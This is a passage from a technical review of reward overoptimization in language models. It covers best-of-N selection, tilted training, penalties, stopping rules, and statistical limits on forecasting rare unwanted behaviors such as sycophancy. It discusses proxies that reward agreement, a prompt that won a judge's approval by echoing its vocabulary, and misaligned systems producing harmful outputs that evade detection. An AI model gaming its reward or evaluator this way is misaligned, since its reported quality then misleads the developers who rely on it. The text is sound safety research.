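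*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The achievable frequencies fill a solid with flat faces. For a single prompt and response, the frequencies are the response probabilities, and a policy reaches a face when some response's probability hits zero.

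Consider a base policy that gives each of these three responses a third of the time:

| Response | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 0 | 0 |
| Correction | 1.5 | 1 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.5 |

Steepest ascent first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which mostly removes nonsense and raises average quality from 0.5 to 0.71. Once the policy reaches the face where nonsense has zero probability, it can raise the proxy further only by replacing corrections with agreement, which lowers quality back to 0.5. True reward can rise along the first stretch only if its direction is within 90° of the proxy's, but each later face changes the policy's direction and may cause true reward to fall. The tilted policy never reaches a face, so its direction changes more gradually. Its quality peaks at 0.64 near β = 1.31 and then declines toward 0.5.

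The same geometry leads to a rule for stopping early. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × size of the proxy reward

The left side is largest when the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction, and it shrinks as faces deflect the path. Once it falls below the threshold, further training would decrease some true reward within θ of the proxy. In the example with three responses, θ is 44° and sin θ is 0.69. The left side, divided by the size of the proxy reward, is 1 on the first stretch and 0.24 on the second, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak.

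Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. True reward dropped after a peak in 19.3% of the experiments, and the rule prevented every drop. But it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it guards against every true reward that θ allows. If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee fails. Applying the rule to a language model would also require reliable estimates of θ and of the distances between distributions over whole responses.

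### Optimizing weights, selections or prompts

A developer can also optimize a model's prompt. Wahi compared prompt optimization with training and best-of-N, using an exact calculation with five possible outputs instead of experiments on language models. Wahi represented training as an exact tilt and prompt changes as a tilt of limited size along one fixed direction. The base policy's average quality was 0.31.

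When the proxy overrated two rare outputs, quality under the tilt rose to 0.67, then fell to 0.40 at β = 20. Under best-of-N, it rose to 0.68, then fell toward 0.10. The tilt would also approach 0.10 at a larger β, so the difference in final quality comes from stopping the comparison at β = 20. The prompt-like method couldn't concentrate on the worst output and ended at 0.60. When the proxy overrated the most common output, training and best-of-N both lowered quality from the start, and the prompt-like method ended at 0.04. A limited method therefore gives little protection against errors in already common responses.

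Prompts resemble weights in that one instruction affects every input that follows it. Wahi reports that in a production system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects didn't change. Limiting the number of edits would not have helped much, since a single line can change a model's behavior more than a long addition.

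## What a measurement at weak optimization supports at strong optimization

Developers often test a behavior at one level of optimization pressure and then deploy or train at a higher one. How far the result carries over depends mostly on the highest-scoring responses, and a small test contains few of them.

### A reassuring result at N = 7

Swap the two groups in the outlier example that Shapira and colleagues constructed. Half of the base responses now show an unwanted behavior. Of these, 99% score 0 and 1% score 3. The other half are good, and all of them score 1. Prevalence of the unwanted behavior under best-of-N is

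P(N) = 0.495^N + (1 − 0.995^N)

The first term is the chance that all N draws are unwanted responses that score 0. The second is the chance that at least one draw is an outlier.

| N | Prevalence | All draws score 0 | An outlier wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 24.5% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 4.2% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| 32 | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 39% | 0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0% | 99.3% |

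A developer who stops at N = 7 has seen prevalence fall from 50% to 4% and may conclude that selection removes the behavior. But the developer cannot infer what happens at N = 1,000 from the prevalence figures up to N = 7.

The scores do provide some evidence of what happens at larger N. At N = 7, outliers already account for about four-fifths of the remaining failures. As N grows, it becomes rarer for a failure to win because all the other samples were just as bad, and more common for one to beat a good response in the same set. Recording which kind each failure is takes no extra work. In 100 independent runs of best-of-7, the chance of seeing at least one outlier win is 97%.

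This check works only if the outliers are common enough to appear in the sample. If they were a hundred times rarer, the same 700 draws would have only about a 3% chance of including one. Prevalence would be 0.8% at N = 7 and climb back to 50% near N = 14,000.

### The whole curve from one pool

The formula given earlier estimates prevalence at every N up to K from a pool of K scored and labeled responses, so the developer doesn't need to run best-of-N at each N. The estimate is unbiased at each N, as Gui and colleagues note, but it can still be very noisy.

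Going down from the top of the pool, the weights of the responses are roughly f, f(1 − f), f(1 − f)² and so on, where f = N/K. Their squares add up to f/(2 − f), so the estimate is about as noisy as an average over

(2 − f)/f = 2K/N − 1

responses. With a pool of 1,000, that is about 200 responses at N = 10, but only 19 at N = 100, three at N = 500 and one at N = 1,000.

In the swapped example, a pool of 1,000 contains five outliers on average, and about 93% of such pools contain between two and nine. The true value at N = 100 is 39%, but the estimate is 19% from a pool with two outliers and 61% from a pool with nine. Nearly every such pool would show that prevalence turns upward, but only roughly how fast.

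Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, though it doesn't make the curve for any single prompt more accurate. Gui and colleagues compute their intervals by resampling whole prompts, and widen them to account for having picked the peak after looking at the curve. A developer who picks the N with the lowest measured prevalence has the same problem, because the lowest point is partly luck. Choosing N on half of the prompts and measuring prevalence on the other half avoids this problem.

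### Reweighting the pool for a tilted policy

The same pool can estimate prevalence under a tilted policy. Give each response i the weight exp(β × rᵢ), where rᵢ is its reward, and compute

(total weight of responses with the behavior) / (total weight of all responses)

This is *importance sampling*, which estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that it needs roughly exp(KL) samples, where KL is the KL divergence of the target distribution from the one sampled. This threshold is fairly sharp on a logarithmic scale when the log weight varies little across the target distribution.

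In the swapped example, the divergence is 1.9 nats at the baseline crossing and 5.0 nats at β = 4, so the rule gives minimums of about 7 and 150 responses. A pool of 150 contains an outlier only about half the time, so a reliable estimate at β = 4 needs several times as many. For best-of-N, the rule gives a minimum of about N/e, which is consistent with needing a pool somewhat larger than N. A policy 10 nats from the base would need about 22,000 responses to each prompt, and one at 20 nats would need nearly half a billion. Reweighting base responses is therefore practical for moderate tilts but not for a policy that training has moved far from the base.

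Estimating a small prevalence to within a given ratio takes more responses. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the number needed depends on the divergence of the target distribution restricted to responses with the behavior. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates their bounds for this case and gives a necessary and sufficient condition that closes the gap between them. One consequence is that if a behavior appears in one in 1,000 base responses, estimating its prevalence takes at least about 1,000 responses at any β, however small.

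The usual check on the weights is the *effective sample size*. One version, from *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), divides the number of responses, K, by exp(D), where D is the KL divergence of the normalized weights from equal weights. The result is K when all weights are equal and 1 when one response has all the weight.

A low effective sample size reliably signals a problem, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. Suppose the developer has 64 responses in the swapped example, half of them good. A sample of that size has a 73% chance of containing no outlier. If it contains none, the effective sample size at β = 4 is 35, which looks healthy, but the estimated prevalence is 1.8% when the true prevalence is 97%. If one of the 64 responses had been an outlier, the effective sample size would have dropped to 1.1 and exposed the problem.

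Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this failure is general. With probability at least 1 − exp(−t/2), every response in a sample smaller than exp(KL − t) has a log-weight at least t/2 below the average log-weight under the target. The estimate then gives such responses a total probability of exactly 1, even if their true probability is tiny. They also warn against judging convergence by the variance of the weighted samples, because it can be small even when the estimate fails in this way.

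Someone with a partly trained model can draw a fresh pool of samples from it and reweight them only for the remaining increase in β. This leaves a smaller divergence to cover if training has closely followed the tilted path, but real optimizers often don't follow it closely.

### Ties and mislabeled top responses

Averaging the labels within each tied block, as before, is correct only if the deployed system breaks ties at random. If it uses another rule, such as returning the shortest response, the ranking should use that rule too.

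Stored scores need the same precision and range as the deployed ones. If the swapped example's pool were saved with scores clipped at 1, the outliers would tie with the good responses and make up 1% of the responses tied for the top score. The estimated prevalence would fall to about 1% and stay there, while a system using the unclipped scores would return almost only outliers at N = 1,000.

Errors by the classifier that labels the behavior matter more. If it wrongly flags a fraction a of good responses and misses a fraction b of unwanted ones, whatever their rank, measured prevalence is

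a + (1 − a − b) × true prevalence

As long as a + b is below 1, this compresses the curve but leaves the turning points and baseline crossings where they were.

Classifier errors concentrated among the top-scoring responses can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the classifier labels every response correctly except the outliers, perhaps because the same features cause errors in both the reward model and the classifier. It is 99.5% accurate, but its measured curve falls steadily to zero while true prevalence rises to 99%. A classifier that wrongly flags good responses with the highest scores would instead show a reversal that doesn't exist. Accuracy on a random sample of responses is almost no help in detecting either problem.

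People can check the labels that matter with modest effort, because the top 3K/N responses in a pool of K carry about 95% of the weight at N. For a pool of 10,000 and N = 1,000, that is about 30 responses per prompt. Human checks may not be enough for every behavior, however. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that escape detection.

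### Averages that turn when no prompt does

The opening section described two prompts whose average curve reverses although neither prompt's own curve does. A similar case shows how this affects a safety test. On half of the prompts, the top-scoring half of responses shows the behavior. On the other half of the prompts, all responses except the top-scoring 1% show it.

| N | Behavior in the top half | Behavior in all but the top 1% | Average |
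|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 75% |
| 6 | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| 71 | 100% | 49% | 75% |
| 500 | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |

A test at N = 6 correctly shows that selection has made the behavior more common on average, but not that it has done so on every prompt. On half of the prompts, the behavior becomes less common from the second draw on. The later drop in the average can also mislead. At N = 500, the average is well below the base rate, but the behavior occurs every time on half of the prompts. If those are the prompts where it does harm, the lower average brings no benefit.

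Averaging across prompts can also hide reversals, so a flat average is no evidence that optimization has left a behavior unchanged. If half of the prompts use the original outlier example and half use the swapped one, the two prevalences always add up to 100%. The average is then exactly 50% at every N and every β, even though the behavior on each prompt swings from one extreme to the other.

Gui and colleagues recommend separate rank curves for prompts or groups of prompts when the average curve has several peaks. Prompts can be grouped by whether prevalence rises or falls over the first few draws. Each group's curve should then be plotted from different responses than those used for grouping. Otherwise, prompts whose prevalence rose by chance are grouped together, and their curve rises even if the behavior didn't really become more common.

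### What an unseen tail can change

Suppose two rank curves agree everywhere except in the top fraction δ of scores. Draw N responses. With probability (1 − δ)^N, none of them lands in that top fraction, and the returned response then has the same chance of showing the behavior under both curves. In all other cases, the two chances differ by at most 1. So the prevalences at N differ by at most

1 − (1 − δ)^N

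Gui and colleagues prove this bound and show that no tighter bound holds in general. The difference reaches the bound when every response in the top fraction shows the behavior under one curve and none does under the other.

A pool limits how large the unseen fraction can be. The share of base responses that would outscore the whole pool exceeds δ with probability (1 − δ)^K. Setting this to 5% for K = 1,000 gives δ ≈ 0.3%. If 1,000 samples show no outlier, then, with 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of responses may still be outliers. Substituting this δ into the bound gives

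1 − 0.05^(N/K)

so only the ratio of N to the pool size matters.

The limit is less severe for an average over many prompts, because the unseen fraction is unlikely to be large on all of them. Given a pool of K responses and N new ones, each of the K + N is equally likely to be the best, so the best is a new one with probability N/(N + K). The unseen tails can therefore change average prevalence by at most about N/(N + K).

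| N, with a pool of 1,000 per prompt | Largest shift on one prompt (95% confidence) | Largest shift in the average over many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 points | 1 point |
| 100 | 26 points | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 95 points | 50 points |
| 10,000 | 100 points | 91 points |

These are worst cases, in which every unseen response behaves opposite to what the developer assumed. They are in addition to the sampling error in the measured part of the curve. To keep the shift on a single prompt below 3 points, the pool must be about 100 times larger than N, and to keep it below 1 point, about 300 times.

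No finite pool rules out a later reversal. Gui and colleagues show that for any pool size and any tolerance, there is a second rank curve that gives the same results within that tolerance up to that size, then returns to its own base rate. For example, a flaw found in one of every 100,000 responses changes prevalence by at most 1 percentage point in pools of up to 1,000 responses, but a pool of 300,000 has a 95% chance of including a response with the flaw.

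For a tilted policy, a limit on how common unseen responses are isn't enough, because their weight grows with their score. Suppose half the responses in a pool of 1,000 score 0 and half score 1, and up to 0.3% of responses remain unseen. If no response can score above 3, unseen responses could make up 3% of the tilted policy at β = 1, 22% at β = 2 and 70% at β = 3. If scores have no upper limit, unseen responses could make up nearly all of it at any positive β.

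### Assumptions that permit extrapolation

Going beyond the pool requires knowledge that the pool itself can't supply.

If the share of responses with the behavior never rises with reward, then by the shape transfer theorem, prevalence never rises with N. A pool can refute this assumption but can't confirm it for scores above its own maximum. Sometimes the assumption isn't needed, because nothing is unseen. On a multiple-choice question, a developer can read the probability of each answer directly from the model. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability that best-of-N returns a particular response when no two have the same score:

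F^N − G^N

where F is the total base probability of responses that score no higher than it, and G is the total for those that score strictly lower. With the complete list of responses, this gives prevalence at every N. A pass/fail reward is nearly as convenient. Only two shares matter, the behavior's prevalence among passing responses and among failing ones, and ordinary sampling can estimate both unless passes or failures are very rare.

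Another basis for extrapolating to strong optimization is the earlier model with independent errors, in which average quality never falls as N grows if the logarithm of the error's density is concave. Gui and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that the share of responses above any fixed quality level never falls as the score rises. This covers behaviors that depend only on quality, such as giving a wrong answer, but not those that also affect the error. For example, agreeing with the user may raise a reward model's score without changing how correct the answer is.

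Two plots can test this model. The first compares the score distributions of good and bad responses. If quality has only two levels and the errors are independent of it, the two distributions should have the same shape, shifted by a constant. If one is more spread out, the errors are not independent of quality. The second plots the logarithm of the share of bad responses that score above s, against s. For log-concave errors, the curve is straight or bends downward. If it flattens at high scores, the errors have a heavier tail or there is a cluster of outliers. In the swapped example, the curve is flat from 0 to 3 because the same 1% of bad responses score above every value in that range.

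Both plots can look fine when the assumption is false. In a pool of 1,000, Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom would be hard to tell from normal ones, but quality eventually declines with Student-t errors and not with normal errors.

The remaining option is to directly bound the share of base responses that both show the behavior and outscore the good ones. To keep their effect below 5 points at N = 1,000, that share must be less than about 0.005%. Showing this by plain sampling would take about 58,000 responses to a single prompt, with no such response among them.

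Importance sampling could reduce the number of samples needed. Angell and colleagues add a vector to a model's internal activations that makes harmful responses more likely, sample from the altered model, and reweight the samples to estimate how often the original model would respond harmfully. They matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. In a test of sycophancy with 20 leading questions, the method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size.

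Their work also suggests that unseen behavior is common. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B produced a single response by always choosing the likeliest next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. They did not score these responses with a reward model, so the harmful ones may not be outliers in reward.

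Adapting the method to outliers would require estimating the probability that a response is both unwanted and highly scored. The altered model would have to produce such responses reasonably often. A model pushed toward harmful answers in general might rarely produce ones that the reward model scores highly, and the estimate would then be far too low without looking unstable.

A limit for one prompt may not hold for a reworded version. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful response was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the worst rewording.

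### Forecasts from extreme-value theory

Extreme-value theory studies the largest values in a sample and seems well suited to the problem. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reviews the theory's central theorem: if the maximum of n independent draws, after shifting and rescaling, converges to a non-trivial distribution as n grows, that distribution is Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. Forecasters assume that the tail already follows one of these patterns and extrapolate from it.

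Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this to a model that will answer far more queries than anyone can test. They start from a query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a response to it shows the behavior. The forecast works as follows:

1. Estimate p for each query in a small evaluation set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
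3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed each one.
4. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

On this scale, a straight line means −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. If the riskiest query in 100 has p = e⁻²⁰ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = e⁻¹⁰, a developer who has not observed a single failure could forecast p = e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, for the riskiest in 10,000 and 8% for the riskiest in 100,000.

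Jones and colleagues tested the straight-line method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, with 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries and 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. In a separate test that used multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and similar behaviors, the straight-line forecasts were off by an average of only 0.05 in probability.

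This method extrapolates over the number of queries, while the model and the way it picks responses stay fixed. The highest risk among n queries can't fall as n grows, so it can't reverse direction. The same is true of the attack success rate in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), where an attacker tries up to N times and succeeds if any attempt works. The statistical model gives each harmful query its own success probability per attempt, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The share of queries for which all N attempts fail is then B(a, b + N)/B(a, b), where B is the beta function, and it falls roughly as N^(−a). Best-of-N selection by reward is different, because an unwanted response among the N draws does harm only if it also has the highest score.

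A developer could adapt the idea to reversals by fitting one tail to the rewards of responses with the behavior and another to the rest. The point where the two tails cross would predict when one group overtakes the other. Suppose good responses scoring more than x points above some threshold make up 0.5 × e^(−2x) of all responses, and unwanted ones make up 0.05 × e^(−x). Good responses are then ten times as common above the threshold, but unwanted ones are the majority of those scoring more than 3 points above it. About one response in 270 scores that high, so the change would appear at N of a few hundred.

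Such a forecast would be imprecise. A pool of 200 contains about ten unwanted responses above the threshold, which gives their decay rate a standard error of about 32%. Moving the rate by one standard error either way changes the predicted N from 270 to 85 or 2,400. The forecast would still detect a reversal caused by a difference in spread, but it would miss the swapped example if the pool contained no outliers, because the scores of 0 and 1 give no information about a cluster at 3. The theorem doesn't help there either, since the maximum settles at 3.

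Later work on forecasts of query risk found the same weakness in practice. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) separate the error of the straight-line forecast into noise, curvature of the tail, and a term for rare kinds of query missing from the evaluation set. The last term always makes the forecast too low. They tested eleven models of 270 million to 32 billion parameters on real user prompts marked as toxic, and scored each prompt by the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models.

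They also built a test in which 0.32% of the queries were specially optimized attack prompts. An evaluation set of 44 queries usually contained none of these prompts, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. A forecaster that sees only the common queries can't do well if they carry little information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model itself so that its highest risks fell on the line, which cut the squared forecast error on new passwords in that test by a factor of about 60. Nobody seems to have tried this with a reward model's scores.

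Angell and colleagues report accurate predictions of the worst-case risk on unseen queries, but their test was easier. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and almost every request had rewordings in both.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which measures how severe open models' errors are, takes a more cautious approach. It fits a slope to the tail of each model's errors but presents the slope only as a summary of shape, "not a calibrated extrapolator". Its estimates of severe errors per million queries come directly from counts on about 4,000 queries. That sample is too small to measure rates much below 250 per million, but the estimates don't depend on a guess about the tail.

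### When deployed pressure stays in the measured range

A developer may reply that none of this matters because the deployed system will never use a larger N than the tests did. This is often a good answer for best-of-N, because the developer sets N and large values bring little benefit by some measures. Beirami and colleagues prove that a best-of-N response beats a base response on the proxy reward at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 99.0% at N = 100 and 99.9% at N = 1,000. They conclude that values below 1,000 already offer very good tradeoffs between win rate and KL divergence. For a system that uses N = 64, a pool of 6,400 responses per prompt limits the effect of the unseen tail to 3 points on a single prompt and 1 point on average.

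The reply is weaker for training, where run length and the optimizer affect how far the policy moves. A developer can record the KL divergence for whole responses and stop training within the range already tested, but two policies at the same divergence may behave quite differently. The reply also assumes that the base policy and the prompts stay the same. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, for a large enough deployment, two query distributions can differ by any amount in their highest risks even when the KL divergence between them is extremely small. A small update to the model or a slight change in its users may therefore not be safe to ignore.

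Pressure can also build up over several stages that each look weak. Developers sometimes fine-tune a model on its own best-of-N responses. If the fine-tuned model reproduces the best-of-7 distribution exactly, drawing seven responses from it and keeping the best is the same as best-of-49 from the original model, because each of the seven is already the best of seven. A third round gives best-of-343. In the swapped example, with the same reward and N in every round, the first round lowers the unwanted behavior from 50% to 4%, the second raises it to 22%, and the third raises it to 82%.

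## Penalties and limits that depend on the amount of optimization

A developer who expects a behavior to return under strong optimization can penalize responses that show it or limit how far selection or training goes. The right penalty or limit depends on how strong the optimization is, so one that works in a test with weak optimization may fail when the optimization is stronger.

### The smallest penalty that holds a behavior at its base rate

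Suppose we subtract λ from the reward of every response with the behavior, then tilt the base policy as before. The weight of each such response shrinks by a factor of exp(βλ), so

odds of the behavior = base odds × (m₁/m₀) × exp(−βλ)

where m₁ and m₀ are the exponential moments of the unpenalized reward with and without the behavior. The behavior stays at its base rate if exp(βλ) = m₁/m₀. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, the behavior is already below its base rate and needs no penalty. The smallest penalty that works is therefore

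λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

Shapira and colleagues derive the same formula another way. They look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the unpenalized tilted policy, among those that show the behavior no more often than the base policy does. They prove that exactly one such policy exists and that it is the tilted policy for the penalized reward. The penalty changes the total probability of each group but not the relative probabilities within it.

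The logarithm is the shift in log-odds from the earlier cumulant series, so when the penalty is positive,

λ = mean gap + β/2 × variance gap + β²/6 × third-cumulant gap + …

When optimization is very weak, the right penalty is the mean reward gap. As β grows, the penalty must also account for differences in spread and skew.

The table uses the swapped outlier example, in which 1% of the unwanted responses score 3, the rest score 0, and the good ones score 1. The last column shows what happens if a developer finds the right penalty at β = 3 and keeps it.

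| β | Unwanted, no penalty | Smallest sufficient λ | Unwanted, λ fixed at 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0 | 22% |
| 2.25 | 50% | 0 | 26% |
| 3 | 80% | 0.47 | 50% |
| 4 | 97% | 0.85 | 82% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 1.23 | 99% |

A developer who tested only up to β = 2 would conclude that no penalty was needed. As β grows further, the required penalty approaches 2, the difference between the highest scores in the two groups. If the labels are swapped, the required penalty starts at 0.97 and falls to zero by β ≈ 2.25, so a penalty tuned at low β would be larger than necessary at higher β.

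A penalty that keeps the prevalence of unwanted responses at the base rate can still change which kind of unwanted response is common. At β = 4 with λ = 0.85, half of all responses are unwanted, as in the base policy, but nearly all of these are outliers, which made up only 0.5% of base responses. If the outliers are the more harmful kind, the penalized policy is much worse than the base policy at the same prevalence.

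The penalty is also hard to estimate because m₁ depends on the outliers. If a sample contains no outliers, the formula gives λ = 0 at every β.

### One penalty for many prompts, and a detector that can fail

Finding a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single λ that keeps the average prevalence over a set of prompts at its base rate. This gives weaker protection. In the earlier mixture of original and swapped outlier prompts, average prevalence never changes, so the formula always gives a penalty of zero, even though at β = 4 the behavior appears in 97% of responses to half of the prompts.

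Applying the penalty requires a detector for the behavior. For sycophancy, it also requires identifying the prompts where the user's belief is false, since agreeing with a true belief is fine. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will be noisy, partly because users often imply a view without stating it, and that optimizing against the detector may exploit its errors.

Even a small detector error rate can leave the true prevalence far above the intended level. Suppose the detector in the swapped example misses one in ten outliers but makes no other errors, so it is 99.95% accurate on base responses. At β = 4, a developer who computes the penalty from its labels gets λ ≈ 0.48. By the detector's labels, the prevalence is then 50%, as intended, but the true figure is 87% because the missed outliers keep their full score of 3.

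Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty and describe this part of their work as theoretical. As support they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who lowered sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a signal of agreement from the reward. That result shows that such a penalty can work, but it doesn't test the formula, which is for tilting. A penalty affects best-of-N only if it changes how the responses rank. In the swapped example, any λ below 2 leaves the outliers on top, including 0.85, the exact value for tilting at β = 4, so best-of-1,000 still returns an unwanted response 99.3% of the time. Once λ exceeds 2, every unwanted response ranks below every good one and the behavior practically disappears. The earlier length correction had a similar weakness, since it removed a correlation over all responses but left a bias among those that best-of-N compares.

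### Choosing the limit from labeled responses

The alternative is to leave the reward alone and stop before the harm begins. HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the pressure at which a little more no longer changes average true quality:

1. Collect a set of responses with both proxy scores and true scores. A language model acting as judge, or a reward model too expensive for everyday use, can supply the true scores.
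2. Replace each proxy score with its quantile u among the base responses.
3. Write the slope of average true quality as a function of the pressure. For best-of-N, the slope is the integral over u of Q(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1), where Q is the rank curve.
4. Find where the slope is zero with a standard numerical method, and round N to a whole number.

The labels can also mark a behavior. In the swapped example, the slope is zero at N ≈ 7.1, so HedgeTune would return N = 7, where the unwanted behavior is rarest. But the slope can also be zero at the worst N, as in the earlier example with two turning points. For best-of-N, estimating the whole curve from the same labels and taking its best point is safer.

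*Soft best-of-N* offers a second control. It draws N responses and returns one, chosen with probability proportional to exp(β × score). At β = 0 this is sampling from the base policy, and at very large β it is ordinary best-of-N. If β stays fixed while N grows, the result approaches the tilted policy, so extra draws eventually stop adding optimization pressure. HedgeTune can choose β here too. It searches for the β at which true quality and the score's quantile have zero covariance among the returned responses. The turning-point condition for tilting is the same, except that it uses the reward instead of its quantile.

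Khalaf and colleagues tested this in their synthetic experiment, with 60,000 responses to a single prompt. When the proxy was wrong only about the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best β beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% in true reward from around N = 50. With trained proxies, tuned soft best-of-N kept the peak quality at large N. If a proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was β = 0, which ignores the proxy. Choosing the best β required knowing the true reward, so these gains are probably close to the most that softening can offer.

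Gui and colleagues tested a simple cap on N. For each of their 65 pairs of task and reward model, they chose the cap using half of the prompts and measured accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. To choose the cap, they first computed the *tail excess*, the accuracy of the four highest-scoring of 32 responses minus the accuracy of all 32. If the tail excess was negative, they picked the most accurate N from eight values between 1 and 32. Otherwise, they kept N = 32. For comparison, they ran soft best-of-N on ranks and chose its strength in the same way.

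| Gain in accuracy over best-of-32 | Cap on N | Soft best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| All 65 pairs | 0.85 points | 0.68 points |
| The six pairs with negative tail excess | 9.24 points | 9.16 points |

The difference between the two methods is too small to be conclusive. Almost all of the 0.85-point average gain comes from the six bad pairs, since 6 × 9.24/65 ≈ 0.85. In four of those six, which account for more than four-fifths of the total gain, the best N was 1, so the cap stopped using the reward model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a labeled sample can reveal when a reward model makes selection worse than random. It is weaker evidence that a cap can be set at a useful stopping point partway along a curve, because only Eurus had a clear one.

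Tail excess predicted well where a cap would help. Gui and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a case where the cap clearly helped has a higher risk score than a case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Tail excess had an AUC of 0.983, but the reward model's ordinary pairwise accuracy did nearly as well as a predictor, with an AUC of 0.972. The cap clearly helped in only nine of the 130 cases, which is too few to tell which predictor is better. If a developer already knows that a reward model ranks ordinary pairs worse than chance, they can tell that selection will hurt without studying its top scores.

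### Giving extreme scores less weight

Exponential weights are what let a few high scores take over the tilted policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace them with weights that grow only linearly. Their method, *inference-time pessimism*, gives a response with reward r the weight

max(0, (r − t)/c)

where c sets how cautious the method is and t is the threshold that makes the average weight 1. These weights come from a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in probability ratios and so punishes large increases in rare responses more than KL does. To apply them, the method draws N responses, solves for t, and goes through the responses one at a time, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first response that it accepts. Once N is large enough for an acceptance to be likely, further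 draws barely change the distribution.

The gain in theory depends on two quantities. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the proxy over base responses, and let C be the *coverage*, which is 10 if the ideal policy returns only correct answers and one in ten base responses is correct. With scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall from the ideal policy's quality by

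- C/N + √N × ε for best-of-N
- √C × ε + c × C + ε²/c for inference-time pessimism

For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, best-of-N's bound is lowest near N = 160, at about 0.19, and reaches 1 by N = 10,000, where it guarantees nothing. Pessimism's bound doesn't depend on N and is just under 0.1 at the best c. But it guarantees only a minimum quality, so if quality is above that minimum at small N, it can still fall with more draws.

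In the swapped example, we can compare the methods directly. Apart from best-of-N, the table assumes unlimited draws.

| Method | Best setting | Unwanted responses | Unwanted at a much stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 7 | 4.2% | 99.3% at N = 1,000 |
| Soft best-of-N on scores | β = 1.30 | 29% | 97% at β = 4 |
| Inference-time pessimism | c = 0.515 | 2.9% | 100% at c = 0.01 |

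At its best setting, pessimism gives an outlier only three times the weight of a good response, so outliers stay rare. But if c is small enough, t rises to 1 and only outliers have any weight. With linear weights, the reversal is easier to avoid but can still happen.

Huang and colleagues tested pessimism with four language models and four reward models. With Phi-3-Mini as the base policy, they compared it with best-of-8,192 and picked the best c for each task and reward model. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy changed as follows, relative to the base policy:

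| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Across three tasks, pessimism did better in eight of twelve comparisons, but only the difference for OASST on this task was clearly larger than the margins of error. Pessimism prevented harm from a bad reward model and made little difference with good ones. The best-of-N results also bear on the earlier question of why accuracy on checkable problems rarely declines. With N far larger than in the other studies of such problems, the smallest reward model left accuracy below the base policy's, while the two largest still gave a substantial gain. This fits the view that weak proxies are the main cause of such declines.

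### Judging the tail from scores alone

Labels are expensive, so a method that needed only the proxy scores would be attractive. Best-of-Tails, which Hsu and colleagues propose, chooses between exponential and linear weights for each prompt:

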